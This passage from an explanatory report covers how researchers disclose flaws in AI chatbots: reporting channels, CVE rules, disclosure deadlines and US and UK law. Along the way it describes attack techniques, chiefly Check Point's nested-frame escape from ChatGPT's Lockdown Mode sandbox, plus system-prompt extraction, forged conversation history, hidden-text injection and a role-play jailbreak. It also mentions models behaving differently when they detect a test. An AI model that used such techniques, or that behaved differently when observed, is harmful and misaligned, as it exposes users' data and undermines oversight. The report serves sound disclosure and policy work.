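An easier form could bring recipients more reports than they can use. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, raised this concern in an interview for *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026). She thinks FLARE-AI could be useful but expects many minor reports, and says such a scheme needs credible organizations behind it.

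Automatic delivery could give companies even more reports to review. If one person sends a weak report to 12 companies, 12 analysts have to reject it. Some security researchers Longpre's team consulted also expected near-identical reports with slightly different prompts, and suggested detecting duplicates by meaning instead of exact wording. This would help, but similar prompts can sometimes exploit different flaws.

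Zhu and colleagues estimate that notifying a dozen organizations by hand could take a day or more, so many researchers will presumably tell only one company. A sensible compromise would be to send a report first to the company most likely to reproduce the flaw, or to a coordinator, and notify the others once someone has confirmed it. That would cause some delay, so researchers should still report an urgent and well-documented flaw to every company involved immediately.

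Shared delivery also creates a security risk, because a large collection of unfixed flaws would be valuable to attackers. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not keeping a central store of reports, but each added recipient still adds an inbox that someone might break into. Small companies may also struggle to connect their systems to receive the reports.

A public body might solve the credibility problem. In June 2026, US Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced a bill on AI flaw reporting. Knight reports that it would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop standards for such reports and run a central database. Members of the FLARE-AI group advised on the bill, so it resembles their proposals.

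### What a coordinator can do

A coordinator is most useful when a researcher can't reach a company or doesn't know how many companies have the same flaw. CERT/CC staff review AI reports with colleagues from an AI security team. If they think a report deserves action, they contact the affected developers, vendors and companies that use the technology in their products. They can also give the flaw a CVE number and publish a vulnerability note, a public warning with advice for users.

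A coordinator such as CERT/CC can't make a company reply. In August 2025, CERT/CC notified Retell AI, which sells software for making automated phone agents, that attackers could use its product to place large numbers of convincing fake calls. It notified four other companies in the same business in September. The warning, *Lack of Sufficient Guardrails Lead to Excessive Agency* (Kriplani, 2025), appeared on November 24 without a statement from any of the five.

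Retell AI used OpenAI's models, but the note doesn't list OpenAI among the companies notified. This makes some sense, because the note attributes the problem to Retell AI's weak guardrails and the freedom it gave its agents. The note's recommendations include a human approval step, which OpenAI couldn't have added to Retell AI's product, although it might have limited the abuse through its own rules for customers.

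The case also shows that a coordinator can decide for itself when to warn the public. CERT/CC did so even though some bounty programs would call this abuse and the note lists no CVE number.

### When a chatbot flaw can get a CVE number

In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring and Householder (2021) considered what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers, the identifiers in the public catalog of vulnerabilities. They thought this might help connect academic researchers, who knew about the flaws, with the people running the affected systems, who often had no clear way to hear about them.

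AI flaws can now get CVE numbers, like other software flaws. Longpre and colleagues mention only two CVE entries related to machine learning, but they must have counted narrowly, because the study of email assistants alone led to more than two.

At the end of March 2026, 502 organizations assigned CVE numbers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026), and many of them are suppliers that cover their own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the organization with the most appropriate scope, often the supplier, the first chance to assign a number. If a flaw is already public and that organization refuses or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body decides whether the flaw is a vulnerability and, if so, has someone else assign a number.

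An organization should normally assign a number if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability within its scope and the flaw is public or will be. The flaw must have a security impact, but it doesn't need to have a fix. These rules give three different results for the bicycle shop.

The raw HTML flaw is the best candidate for a number because the vendor supplies the same code to every shop, so all of them would share one. The order lookup is a weaker candidate because the shop wrote it for itself. Under the rules, assigners should not give numbers to products that were never publicly available, and they would also have to judge whether one shop's lookup is a product.

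The hidden-text flaw is the hardest to classify. Under the rules, a way around an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not be treated as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or badly implemented. A single message that slips past a guardrail would therefore not usually qualify. Eurostar's server checked the signature on only the newest message. That was a specific implementation error, so it would have been more likely to qualify, provided that it had a security impact.

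The chatbot inherits the hidden-text weakness from the model, so the assigner must also decide whether a company can use the model securely. If it can, for example by giving the chatbot fewer tools, each vulnerable chatbot gets its own number. If it can't, the underlying flaw gets a single number. When the assigner isn't sure, the rules recommend separate numbers for the chatbots. For now, public records therefore tend to list the flaw under the companies that build on models, which seems fair if they could have limited the damage but less so otherwise.

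The rules also require a supplier that assigns its own CVE numbers to notify a component's maker when it learns of a vulnerability in that component, if the maker assigns numbers too. This requirement is stronger than the usual practice for AI reports, but it doesn't apply to chatbot vendors that haven't joined the CVE program.

Small vendors may soon receive more reports from AI companies. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* is a six-month trial that lets leading AI companies assign CVE numbers to flaws they find in other people's software. A person must validate each finding, and the company must notify the supplier before publishing. If the supplier doesn't assign its own CVE numbers, the AI company can assign one and publish after 72 hours, unless another authorized organization has already assigned one. Those 72 hours could pass before a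 chatbot vendor that checks its security inbox once a week sees the report.

### Why hosted chatbots often get no number

Many customer chatbots run entirely on a vendor's server, and flaws in such services have often gone without CVE numbers. For a time, only the provider could assign or request one. Art, a contributor to the Full Disclosure mailing list, explained this after someone complained that two numbers for a hosted service had been withdrawn. He wrote that the current rules have no such restriction and that it would have been better to keep both entries and label them as affecting only a hosted service.

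Companies still have less reason to assign CVE numbers to flaws in hosted services than to flaws in installed software. Customers can use a CVE entry for installed software to see which version to replace, but the provider of a hosted service can repair a flaw without telling anyone. CVE rules don't allow a number for a flaw that nobody will make public, so a flaw repaired quietly gets no entry. SecurityWeek reports, however, that Google Cloud numbers critical flaws in its services and labels them to show that customers don't need to do anything.

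That label would be wrong for some chatbot flaws. If a vendor's server had exposed the bicycle shop's conversations for six months, fixing the server would stop further leaks, but the shop would still need to find out whose messages were exposed and decide whether to tell them. The CVE rules recommend disclosing and numbering a flaw when someone other than the supplier has to act or assess the risk, and the shop would have to do both. The shop shouldn't rely on a public entry to learn about the problem, so when it buys the chatbot, it can ask for a contract that requires the vendor to notify it directly of any flaw that exposed its customers' data.

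## How long should a researcher wait before publishing?

Disclosure policies normally give a company 45 to 90 days to repair a flaw before the finder publishes it, according to CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy*, which also advises both sides to treat a stated deadline as the start of a negotiation.

A disclosure deadline is a guess at when waiting starts to do more harm than publishing. Suppose a researcher discovers that a shop's chatbot will show any user other customers' orders. If she publishes that day, attackers can use the flaw before the shop's developer has read about it. If she says nothing for a year, customers keep giving the chatbot their addresses, and the shop has little reason to hurry.

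The 45-day limit also gives researchers a reason to be patient. According to the questions and answers in CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, people who find flaws often feel that they have to go public to force a repair if they have no responsible route to publication. CERT/CC says on the same page that the limit isn't shorter because large organizations already find 45 days tough to meet.

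### The current deadlines

The table shows how three policies would apply to a report made on June 11, 2025, the day Pen Test Partners first wrote to Eurostar. Project Zero is a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, and Transluce is a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

| Policy | Usual limit | Limit for a report made on June 11, 2025 | What can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days, with or without a patch | July 26 | Shorter for active attacks or very serious threats; longer for changes to a standard or the core of an operating system |
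| Transluce | Generally 60 days at most, for security vulnerabilities | August 10 | Longer if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort |
| Project Zero | 90 days, with or without a patch | September 9 | Seven days if attackers are already using the flaw; earlier if the company asks |

Pen Test Partners published after 194 days, 104 days later than the longest of these limits. None of the policies bound the firm, and Transluce's dates only from August 2026. The long wait probably did Eurostar's customers little harm, since Ross Donald had found no route to their data, but it would have been much too long if the chatbot had been revealing their bookings.

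Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* also allows a delay when publication would probably cause very widespread harm that waiting could prevent. The team has granted five such exceptions in 12 years. CERT/CC is more flexible. It notified Retell AI of the problem with its phone agents in August 2025 and published on November 24, at least 85 days later.

The deadline also depends on when the count starts. CERT/CC typically counts its 45 days from its own first attempt to reach the company. If Pen Test Partners had asked CERT/CC for help on July 7, when the firm resorted to LinkedIn, and CERT/CC had written to Eurostar the same day, the deadline would have been August 21.

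### Why the deadlines are getting shorter

Until November 2026, Project Zero gave companies 90 days to repair a flaw and, if they met that deadline, another 30 days for customers to install the patch. A flaw repaired on day 47 became public on day 77, and one repaired on day 89 became public on day 119. Now the team publishes both on day 90. It plans to cut the limit to 60 days on February 2, 2027, and to 30 days on January 3, 2028.

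AI is the reason for the change, as Silvanovich explains in *Policy and Disclosure* (2026). Language models make it more likely that an attacker will find the same flaw during the waiting period. They can also work out almost immediately what a patch repairs, so the extra 30 days gave users "a false sense of secrecy". The team also now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it has no time to negotiate over each one. Anthropic is making a similar change for flaws it finds in other people's software, with limits of 30 or 45 days from January 2027 (Anthropic, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026).

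Many companies aren't ready for a 30-day limit. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page lists the flaws the team has reported and how long each repair took. On November 3, 2026, it listed 57 resolved reports from that year. Companies had resolved 19 within 30 days, 36 within 60 and 54 within 90. Another six reports were past the deadline and still unfixed. A 30-day rule would have made two thirds of the resolved flaws public before they were repaired. The true share might be higher, because more than 40 recent reports were still open.

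Companies that receive many of the team's reports had objected that an immediate cut would expose unfixed flaws while they were still improving their processes. They also warned that their staff might fix Project Zero's findings before more serious flaws, and that companies with no hope of meeting the deadline might stop trying. Silvanovich accepts enough of this to phase the change in over 14 months. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, objects more broadly that the speed of AI shouldn't override a process that depends on people and trust. Fox writes for Red Hat, a software company that has to fix reported flaws itself, but the worry about small teams is reasonable.

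Short deadlines suit hosted chatbots better than phones and operating systems, which make up much of Project Zero's list. The bank in Positive Security's case and Paradox.ai both reported fixes within hours. Short deadlines work less well for a plugin that thousands of small websites install, because each owner has to update it.

Project Zero uses the same deadline for every flaw it reports, whatever the severity. Silvanovich points out that severity affects how much damage attackers can do with a flaw, not how likely they are to find it. A severe flaw also makes it more harmful both to publish too early, which helps attackers, and to wait too long, which leaves customers exposed. Severity is therefore a good reason for a company to handle a report first, but a less obvious reason for a researcher to change the publication date.

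### The Lockdown Mode flaw

In June 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that restricts connections to outside servers to make it harder for a prompt injection to send a user's data to an attacker. The security company Check Point found a way around it, as The Hacker News reported in *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026).

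ChatGPT can preview web pages inside a conversation. It shows them in a sandbox and intercepts their direct attempts to open new windows. Check Point's researchers created another frame inside the preview, which gave them a copy of the window-opening function that ChatGPT did not intercept. A window opened this way was outside the sandbox and could send the user's messages to an attacker. The attacker could deliver the malicious page through a shared chat, for example.

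OpenAI fixed the flaw on September 18, and Check Point's findings appeared 48 days later, on November 5. The Hacker News doesn't say when the flaw was reported to OpenAI. Because the flaw was a way around Lockdown Mode, the report must have come after that feature launched, so the fix took at most about three and a half months.

Check Point was right to wait for the repair, since people who switch on Lockdown Mode presumably have something to protect. The benefit of waiting another 48 days is less clear. The delay may have given people time to update the desktop app, if it needed updating, but anyone who had relied on the setting over the summer learned only in November that it could have failed.

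About a week before Check Point's findings came out, another company, Parameter Labs, described a separate flaw in the same preview feature. The flaw let an attacker take over an account through a shared link. The two teams had evidently been studying the same small part of ChatGPT at around the same time, and attackers may have been too.

### Transluce's tests for behavioral flaws

Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 27, 2026, applies its 60-day limit only to security vulnerabilities in publicly available systems. The flaw must be reproducible and clearly undesirable, have a specific, feasible fix, and allow malicious people to do concrete harm soon. Transluce includes a few severe jailbreaks, such as universal ones, which Google's bounty would reject. It may also warn the developers of other AI systems that it thinks a vulnerability could affect.

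Most of Transluce's findings are what it calls behavioral flaws, such as flattery, manipulation, hate speech and a model's tendency to behave differently when it detects signs of a test. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing these findings. Coordinated disclosure assumes that a fix is coming and that secrecy protects people until it arrives, and either assumption may be false for a behavioral flaw.

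Transluce considers whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it within a reasonable notice period, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot tends to agree with customers. A customer who believes a double dose of a painkiller is safe asks about it, and the chatbot says it is.

No patch will remove a model's general tendency to agree with people, although the pharmacy could stop the chatbot from answering questions about doses. The pharmacy's response to earlier reports is the best guide to how quickly it would do so. Secrecy would do almost nothing to protect customers, because an attacker gains little from knowing that a chatbot is too agreeable. Customers who knew about the flaw might ask a pharmacist instead. The tests therefore favor publishing soon, perhaps after calling the pharmacy so that it can switch off answers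 about doses first.

A researcher should wait, however, before publishing a phrase that makes a chatbot write recruitment messages for an extremist group, if the developer could block the phrase within a week. Recruiters could use it immediately, while ordinary customers would gain little from reading it.

These tests leave a lot to judgment, as Transluce acknowledges, and the organization applying them benefits from the attention that publication brings. A developer also can't predict whether it will get a warning. A few days' notice would be a sensible minimum in most cases, since it would be little trouble for the researcher and would give the developer a chance to correct factual mistakes.

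### Dangerous details and hostile developers

Transluce may withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as details that would help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. It is especially cautious about open-weight models because their developers can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. It sometimes gives developers more detail than it publishes.

Under another exception, Transluce may give no advance warning to a developer that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers or that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor. A researcher who expects a legal threat has good reason not to tell the developer about a finding two months before publishing it. The exception also gives developers an incentive to promise not to sue.

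Researchers who report flaws in customer chatbots should use this exception sparingly. Eurostar's policy had no safe harbor, so the exception would have allowed the researchers to publish on the first day. The same would be true of many small shops that have never heard of a safe harbor, and their customers would suffer from the surprise. A researcher who fears retaliation can report through a coordinator instead. CERT/CC gives the company the reporter's name unless the reporter asks it not to.

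### Requirement 5.4 of AEF-1

Transluce wrote its policy partly to meet AEF-1, a standard and checklist for organizations that independently test AI systems. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of such organizations, published it on December 4, 2025. Transluce says requirement 5.4 obliges evaluators to publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they find during independent evaluations. The 60-day limit seems to be Transluce's own choice.

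Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page, so it is following a rule it helped create. The European Union's AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026).

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 has large gaps in its rules on conflicts of interest. He says the standard can't stop an evaluator's hope of future access from influencing its current work. An evaluator that needs a developer's cooperation for its next project may be reluctant to publish on day 60 if the developer asks for more time. Requirement 5.4 doesn't remove that pressure, but once an evaluator has published a deadline, outsiders can ask why the evaluator missed it.

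### When the company never replies

None of the three policies in the table gives extra time to a company that doesn't reply, and some researchers give such a company less. RCE Security's *Disclosure Policy* says the firm wants an update at least every two weeks and will publish after 45 days if none arrives. OpenSSF's *Outbound Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a model policy for people who report flaws in open-source software, allows 90 days only if the reporter gets a reply within 21 days. For the Eurostar report, the 21 days would have ended on July 2.

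According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, some researchers publish after giving notice to an unresponsive company, and others ask CERT/CC to help reach it. CERT/CC can decline a valid report because the flaw is minor or its staff are busy, and it might well have declined the Eurostar report. The researcher then has to coordinate the disclosure. If a vendor supplies the chatbot, the researcher should tell the vendor about the flaw before publishing. The researcher should also send the company a final message with the publication date, using a different contact from the one that ignored the earlier messages.

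A researcher can also announce early that they have reported a flaw. Since July 2025, Project Zero has named the company, the product, the report date and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, while keeping the technical details private (Willis, 2025). A similar notice in June 2025 might have reached someone at Eurostar who knew where the old inbox was.

A public notice that names the flawed product would be riskier for a small chatbot than for most of the products on Project Zero's list. An operating system has millions of lines of code, so knowing its name helps an attacker very little. A shop's chatbot may have only one text box and two tools, and an attacker who knows it has a flaw could find it within hours. The researcher could name only the company, or publish a notice only for flaws that would be hard to find again.

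### When nobody can fully repair the flaw

Prompt injection still affects all large language models, as The Hacker News notes. Lockdown Mode limits the damage but disables some useful features. A researcher who waits for a complete fix to a flaw like this may never publish the findings.

Transluce's 60-day limit doesn't cover flaws without a feasible fix, because its definition of a security vulnerability excludes them. CERT/CC allows more time when a repair requires hard changes, such as a new version of a technical standard, which makes sense if somebody is working on the change. For a shop's chatbot, the researcher can base the deadline on what the shop can do, such as disconnecting the order lookup or no longer accepting uploaded documents. Either step should take days rather than months.

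Under Project Zero's new rule, the team still tracks repairs, but they no longer affect the publication date, which avoids arguments about whether a partial repair is good enough. Silvanovich expects such arguments to become more complicated as companies try measures other than patches, such as temporarily switching off part of a program. A chatbot researcher could likewise publish on the agreed day and report how often the attack worked before and after the company responded, for example in 14 of 20 tries before it added a filter and 3 of 20 afterward. These figures are more useful to other deployers than a statement that the company has "addressed" the issue.

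The article doesn't need to include the exact text of the attack. Transluce may withhold some of the prompts it used so it can check later whether the developer has fixed the broader problem. Otherwise, a developer could block the published prompts and leave the weakness in place.

### When a bounty contract forbids publication

A researcher who has signed a non-disclosure agreement, as OpenAI's biological bounty requires, can't simply publish on day 60. When a binding agreement conflicts with Transluce's own policy, Transluce promises only to try to follow the policy's spirit. RCE Security likewise makes publication depend on any non-disclosure agreement it already has with the company.

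Researchers should therefore negotiate before signing. They should ask whether the duty of secrecy ends when the company fixes the flaw or on a fixed date, and whether they may privately warn other developers whose models could have the same weakness. If the answers are unacceptable, they can turn down the bounty and use an unpaid channel. They should read that channel's terms too, since Eurostar's unpaid program also required confidentiality and gave no end date.

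Evaluators have begun to object to such terms. In September 2026, more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter about outside organizations that work inside AI companies. The letter calls for these organizations to keep full editorial control and to be open about their findings, their access and the terms of the evaluation. It doesn't cover bounty hunters, but openness about their terms would help too. If a company discloses that its testers have signed non-disclosure agreements, customers will know not to treat the testers' silence as a sign that they found nothing.

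## What does the law say about testing a chatbot and handling the report?

Computer crime laws mostly punish people who access a computer, or part of one, without permission. They are hard to apply to chatbots, because a company that puts a chatbot on its website invites everyone to type into it, and a visitor may get something the company meant to hide just by asking. Researchers therefore need to know whether typing into a public chat window can ever count as access without permission.

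### Can a message be unauthorized access?

The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which dates from the 1980s. It prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, or exceeding authorized access, and obtaining information as a result. Courts apply it to almost any computer connected to the internet, including the server behind a shop's chatbot. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue.

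Federal courts used to disagree about whether breaking a website's terms of use was enough to violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) warned that a researcher might violate the act just by testing a system in a way its terms prohibited.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had searched a police database for information he planned to sell. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he hadn't violated the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his reason. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down. Someone who is allowed to use a computer doesn't violate the act by misusing information they are entitled to access, but does violate it by taking information from files, folders or databases that are off limits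 to them.

According to the American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, the *Van Buren* ruling did not fully settle the earlier disagreement. In particular, the Court left open whether a gate must be a technical barrier or can also be a written rule.

*Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Albert, Penney and Kumar, 2024) applies the ruling to prompt injection. Someone who gets around a login to reach a private chatbot clearly lacks authorization, and good intentions are no defense. The law is harder to apply to public chatbots because nobody knows what their separate "areas" are. If the chat box and the system prompt are separate areas, a message that extracts the prompt might take the visitor from the first into the second.

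Albert and colleagues find support in *Van Buren* for two readings. Under the first, a person has to enter the forbidden area. A visitor who talks a chatbot into revealing a secret has not entered anything, and is more like a thief who tricks someone behind a closed door into answering. Under the second, obtaining off-limits information is enough, even through a part of the system that is open to everyone. If a simple filter can put information off limits, a message that gets past the filter could be a crime. Albert and colleagues consider this second reading plausible but far from certain. Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, also concludes that some prompt injection may violate federal law.

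*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) takes the other side. Suppose a model refuses to write a password-cracking tool, so the user asks for an example of a forbidden tool for a cybersecurity class. The user has avoided a weak restriction by asking a different question, without stealing a password or bypassing any restriction in the code. The paper concludes that calling this hacking would be a stretch.

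This seems the better view of ordinary prompting, because otherwise a customer who got a shoe shop's chatbot to help with homework might be committing a federal offense. But researchers can't count on every company to agree. Albert and colleagues point out that OpenAI told a court in 2024 that the New York Times had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts.

### Three tests of one chatbot

Suppose any visitor can use a shop's chatbot and the shop has published no policy that permits testing. A researcher could ask for the system prompt, edit the conversation history or open another customer's chat.

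Asking for the system prompt carries the least risk, because the researcher uses the chat box as the shop intended and the model answers. A rule against such questions in the shop's terms probably wouldn't change this under the CFAA, although the shop might still sue for breach of contract. ZwillGen's *Federal Court Rules Cease-and-Desist Letter Insufficient to Revoke Authorization for CFAA Claim* (2024) describes a case in which the cosmetics company L'Occitane argued that its letter had withdrawn permission to use its public website. A federal court in California disagreed because the company had not set up a technical barrier.

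Testing a chatbot still carries some legal risk. In February 2025, the medical AI company OpenEvidence sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, alleging that it violated the CFAA by using prompt injection to extract OpenEvidence's system prompt. A company is more likely to sue a competitor that wants to copy its product than a researcher who reports a flaw, but the legal theory would be the same.

Editing the conversation history is riskier, especially if the server checks it. The plugins in Kaya's study accepted whatever history the browser sent, so a researcher who changed it bypassed no barrier. Eurostar's server had a signature check, which Ross Donald got past by altering an older message. A court would be more likely to treat that as bypassing a technical barrier. But the guardrail controlled what the model would discuss, not who could open a file, so it may not have been a gate in the *Van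 Buren* sense.

A court would also look at what the edited history achieved. A researcher who gets only a silly answer has obtained very little that could be off limits. If the forged message makes the chatbot cancel a real order, a separate part of the CFAA may apply. It prohibits intentionally causing damage by sending a command, and damage includes harm to the integrity or availability of data. Albert and colleagues note that courts generally don't count disclosing information alone as damage, so a leaked system prompt would probably not qualify.

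Opening another customer's chat is the most dangerous of the three, because the chat contains someone else's information and would be off limits under either reading. The researcher could argue there was no gate, since the server gave any chat to anyone who changed a number in the address. Andrew Auernheimer was in a similar position after he and a friend collected about 114,000 iPad owners' email addresses from AT&T by submitting one device number after another. A jury convicted him in 2012. An appeals court threw out the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state, and it remarked that nobody had shown he got past a password or similar barrier. By then, he had spent more than a year in prison.

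Researchers can avoid most of this risk by testing with two accounts of their own.

Planted instructions also raise the question of who accessed the computer. If a researcher hides a prompt in a product review and a customer's chatbot obeys it, the customer's request triggers the access, even though the customer doesn't know about the prompt. Albert and colleagues think this makes it harder to prove that anyone intentionally accessed the computer without authorization.

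In August 2026, a federal appeals court considered Amazon's attempt to keep Perplexity's AI browser off its site. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin from the advocacy project Disclose.io, the court held that a person who directs an AI agent to a website is the one who accesses it. A researcher who sends an agent to test a chatbot should therefore expect to be held responsible for whatever the agent opens. The agent in this case was doing what its user wanted, so the ruling doesn't settle who is responsible when a stranger's planted text takes over an agent.

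### What the Justice Department's policy covers

In May 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors that they "should decline prosecution" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) when the evidence shows that someone did, and intended to do, good-faith security research. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) quotes the instruction. The policy defines such research as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to improve security or safety. Looking for flaws in order to extort the owner doesn't qualify.

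The policy gives careful researchers valuable protection. Someone who opened one stranger's chat by accident, stopped and reported it would have a good argument that the policy applied, but someone who downloaded 10,000 chats to make the report more impressive would not. The policy was still in place in August 2026, when Disclose.io published its review of state AI bills.

But the policy is an instruction to federal prosecutors, and it expressly gives defendants no right they can enforce in court. The department can also change it without asking Congress.

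A private company decides for itself whether to sue. In a typical civil case under the CFAA, it has to show a violation and at least $5,000 in losses. The losses can be easy to show. If the company hires a consultant at $300 an hour to investigate the report, the cost passes $5,000 in 17 hours.

In *Shooting the Messenger*, Pfefferkorn (2022) examined whether companies can count the cost of repairing a flaw as a loss when they sue the researcher who disclosed it. The Supreme Court suggested in *Van Buren* that losses should be limited to technological harm, such as corrupted files. Pfefferkorn found that lower courts followed this suggestion only where their own earlier decisions already defined loss narrowly. A researcher's legal risk may therefore depend partly on where the company sues. Some courts may let companies charge researchers for a repair that was needed anyway, which seems perverse.

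State prosecutors don't have to follow the policy either. In November 2024, Virginia's highest court interpreted the state's computer fraud law broadly. Geiger and Chopra write in *Virginia Supreme Court Expands Computer Crime Law* that, under this interpretation, any unauthorized use of a computer could become a state hacking crime. A researcher whose test falls outside the CFAA under *Van Buren* could still be charged under a law like Virginia's.

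The policy also covers only the CFAA, not fraud laws. Testers often lie to chatbots, and *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) identifies such false statements as a further legal risk because fraud laws punish some kinds of deception. In one well-known jailbreak, the user asks the model to play their grandmother, who supposedly made explosives. That lie shouldn't matter much if the researcher gets only text. Pretending to be a manager to get a refund is different because it takes the shop's money. A tester who wants to show that a chatbot will approve false refunds should use their own order and get the shop's permission first.

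It is unclear how far the policy protects tests of AI safety. The department issued it six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its definition requires the researcher to be looking for a security flaw. Checking whether a bank's chatbot reveals other people's balances easily fits that definition, but checking whether it gives worse advice to customers with foreign names may not, even if the researcher uses the same account and sends similar messages. The definition lists safety as a permitted use for the results, so a researcher could argue for a broader reading, but prosecutors don't have to accept it.

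The uncertainty matters most when a safety test involves getting past a technical barrier, such as a login. If the researcher only types questions into a public chat box, the better reading of *Van Buren* is that this is not a federal computer crime.

### Copyright law and the AI exemption

Research that one law permits may still violate another. *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) treats the CFAA, copyright and contracts as separate risks. It separately discusses section 1201 of US copyright law, which prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Encryption on a film is the usual example, but software is also copyrighted, so the ban can affect people who take programs apart to find flaws.

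Every three years, the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office, and one of them covers good-faith security research on computer programs. It applies to a device the researcher lawfully acquired, or to a computer whose owner or operator has given permission. Kaya's team could have relied on the first part if they had needed to break a lock on a plugin installed on their own test site. An outsider testing a hosted chatbot doesn't own the server, so they would need the operator's permission. The exemption doesn't protect researchers from other laws, including the CFAA.

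In the 2024 round, researchers asked for a new exemption for studying generative AI, such as testing it for bias and other harmful output. The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote in support. The Librarian of Congress rejected the request that October, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who runs the Copyright Office.

The Register of Copyrights took the researchers' concerns seriously but concluded that section 1201 was not their main cause. Researchers mostly feared that companies would suspend their accounts or enforce their terms of use, and an exemption from section 1201 can't stop a company from closing an account. The researchers also hadn't shown that common methods, such as prompt injection, bypass the kind of access control that the section protects.

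The refusal therefore did less harm than it might seem, because researchers don't need an exemption for prompt injection if it usually doesn't violate section 1201. However, the Register's opinion doesn't bind every court, and a researcher who decrypts a protected model or program would be in a much weaker legal position than one who uses prompt injection.

The next round of rulemaking has begun, and *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported in September that four petitioners had asked the Copyright Office to renew the existing security exemption. Nobody had objected by then, so renewal seemed likely. The comment period ended on September 28. A renewal would keep the current protection in place after October 2027 but would not add the exemption for AI research that the Librarian rejected in 2024.

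### Ten state AI bills

Disclose.io reviewed ten bills from seven states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). By August 24, four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. All ten regulate large developers of the most advanced models, who may have to publish safety plans, assess catastrophic risks and report incidents. New York and Massachusetts set the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue. These bills therefore don't cover a shop's customer chatbot, although they may cover the company that developed its model.

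None of the bills creates an offense for researchers or gives them a safe harbor. A Michigan bill and one of the Illinois bills require developers to plan for any cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model," without distinguishing an attacker from a tester who has permission. Disclose.io is concerned that developers may find it simplest to make their models refuse anything that sounds like hacking. A model could then refuse to help a researcher write a harmless test for a chatbot.

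Under those two bills, harm counts only if it involves more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. No test of a shop's chatbot would cause that much harm. Disclose.io acknowledges this and calls its concern an inference. It also notes that developers were refusing such requests before any state drafted a bill, so it will be hard to tell how many refusals the laws cause.

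California's law and several like it concern AI systems that carry out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. A test directed by a person falls outside that definition, but an automated scanner might fall within it. Connecticut avoids this problem better by defining a cyberattack as access that is unauthorized or exceeds the permission granted. Disclose.io recommends this wording to other states, though it would help hired testers more than outsiders, who often have no clear permission.

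California's law has applied since January 1, 2026. Connecticut's rules for these developers were due to start on October 1, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027. The other bills were at various stages in August. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would override many state AI laws, but it had no hearing scheduled then and doesn't protect researchers either.

### Britain's computer crime law

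In Britain, the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offense to use a computer intending to get unauthorized access to a program or data. The person must know the access is unauthorized, but doesn't have to cause harm or bypass a technical barrier. The maximum sentence for the basic offense is two years in prison. Anyone who also intends to impair a computer, or is reckless about doing so, faces up to ten years.

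The act covers hosted chatbots, since they run on computers and hold data. Access is authorized if the person entitled to control it has consented, so the legality of a test depends largely on what the company has allowed visitors to do. Asking an ordinary question is plainly authorized. Asking for the system prompt probably is too, unless the visitor knows that the company forbids it. Forging a conversation history is harder to defend. Someone who deliberately opens a stranger's chat, knowing they have no permission, appears to commit the basic offense even if they report the flaw an hour later.

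The UK's Computer Misuse Act contains no public-interest defense for researchers. According to Computer Weekly, campaigners began calling for reform in January 2020, and a survey later that year by their group, CyberUp, found that 80 percent of security professionals worried about prosecution for doing their jobs. The Home Office has a channel for reporting vulnerabilities, but people who follow its rules could still face prosecution, according to Digital Watch's *UK Home Office’s new vulnerability reporting policy creates legal risks*.

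In December 2025, Security Minister Dan Jarvis said the government was considering a defense for researchers who "meet certain safeguards," as CyberUp Campaign's *Security Minister* (2025) reported. Such a defense would be written into the act, and a defendant could rely on it in court. In May 2026, the government announced that it would reform the act, and CyberUp said the change would be part of a new National Security Bill.

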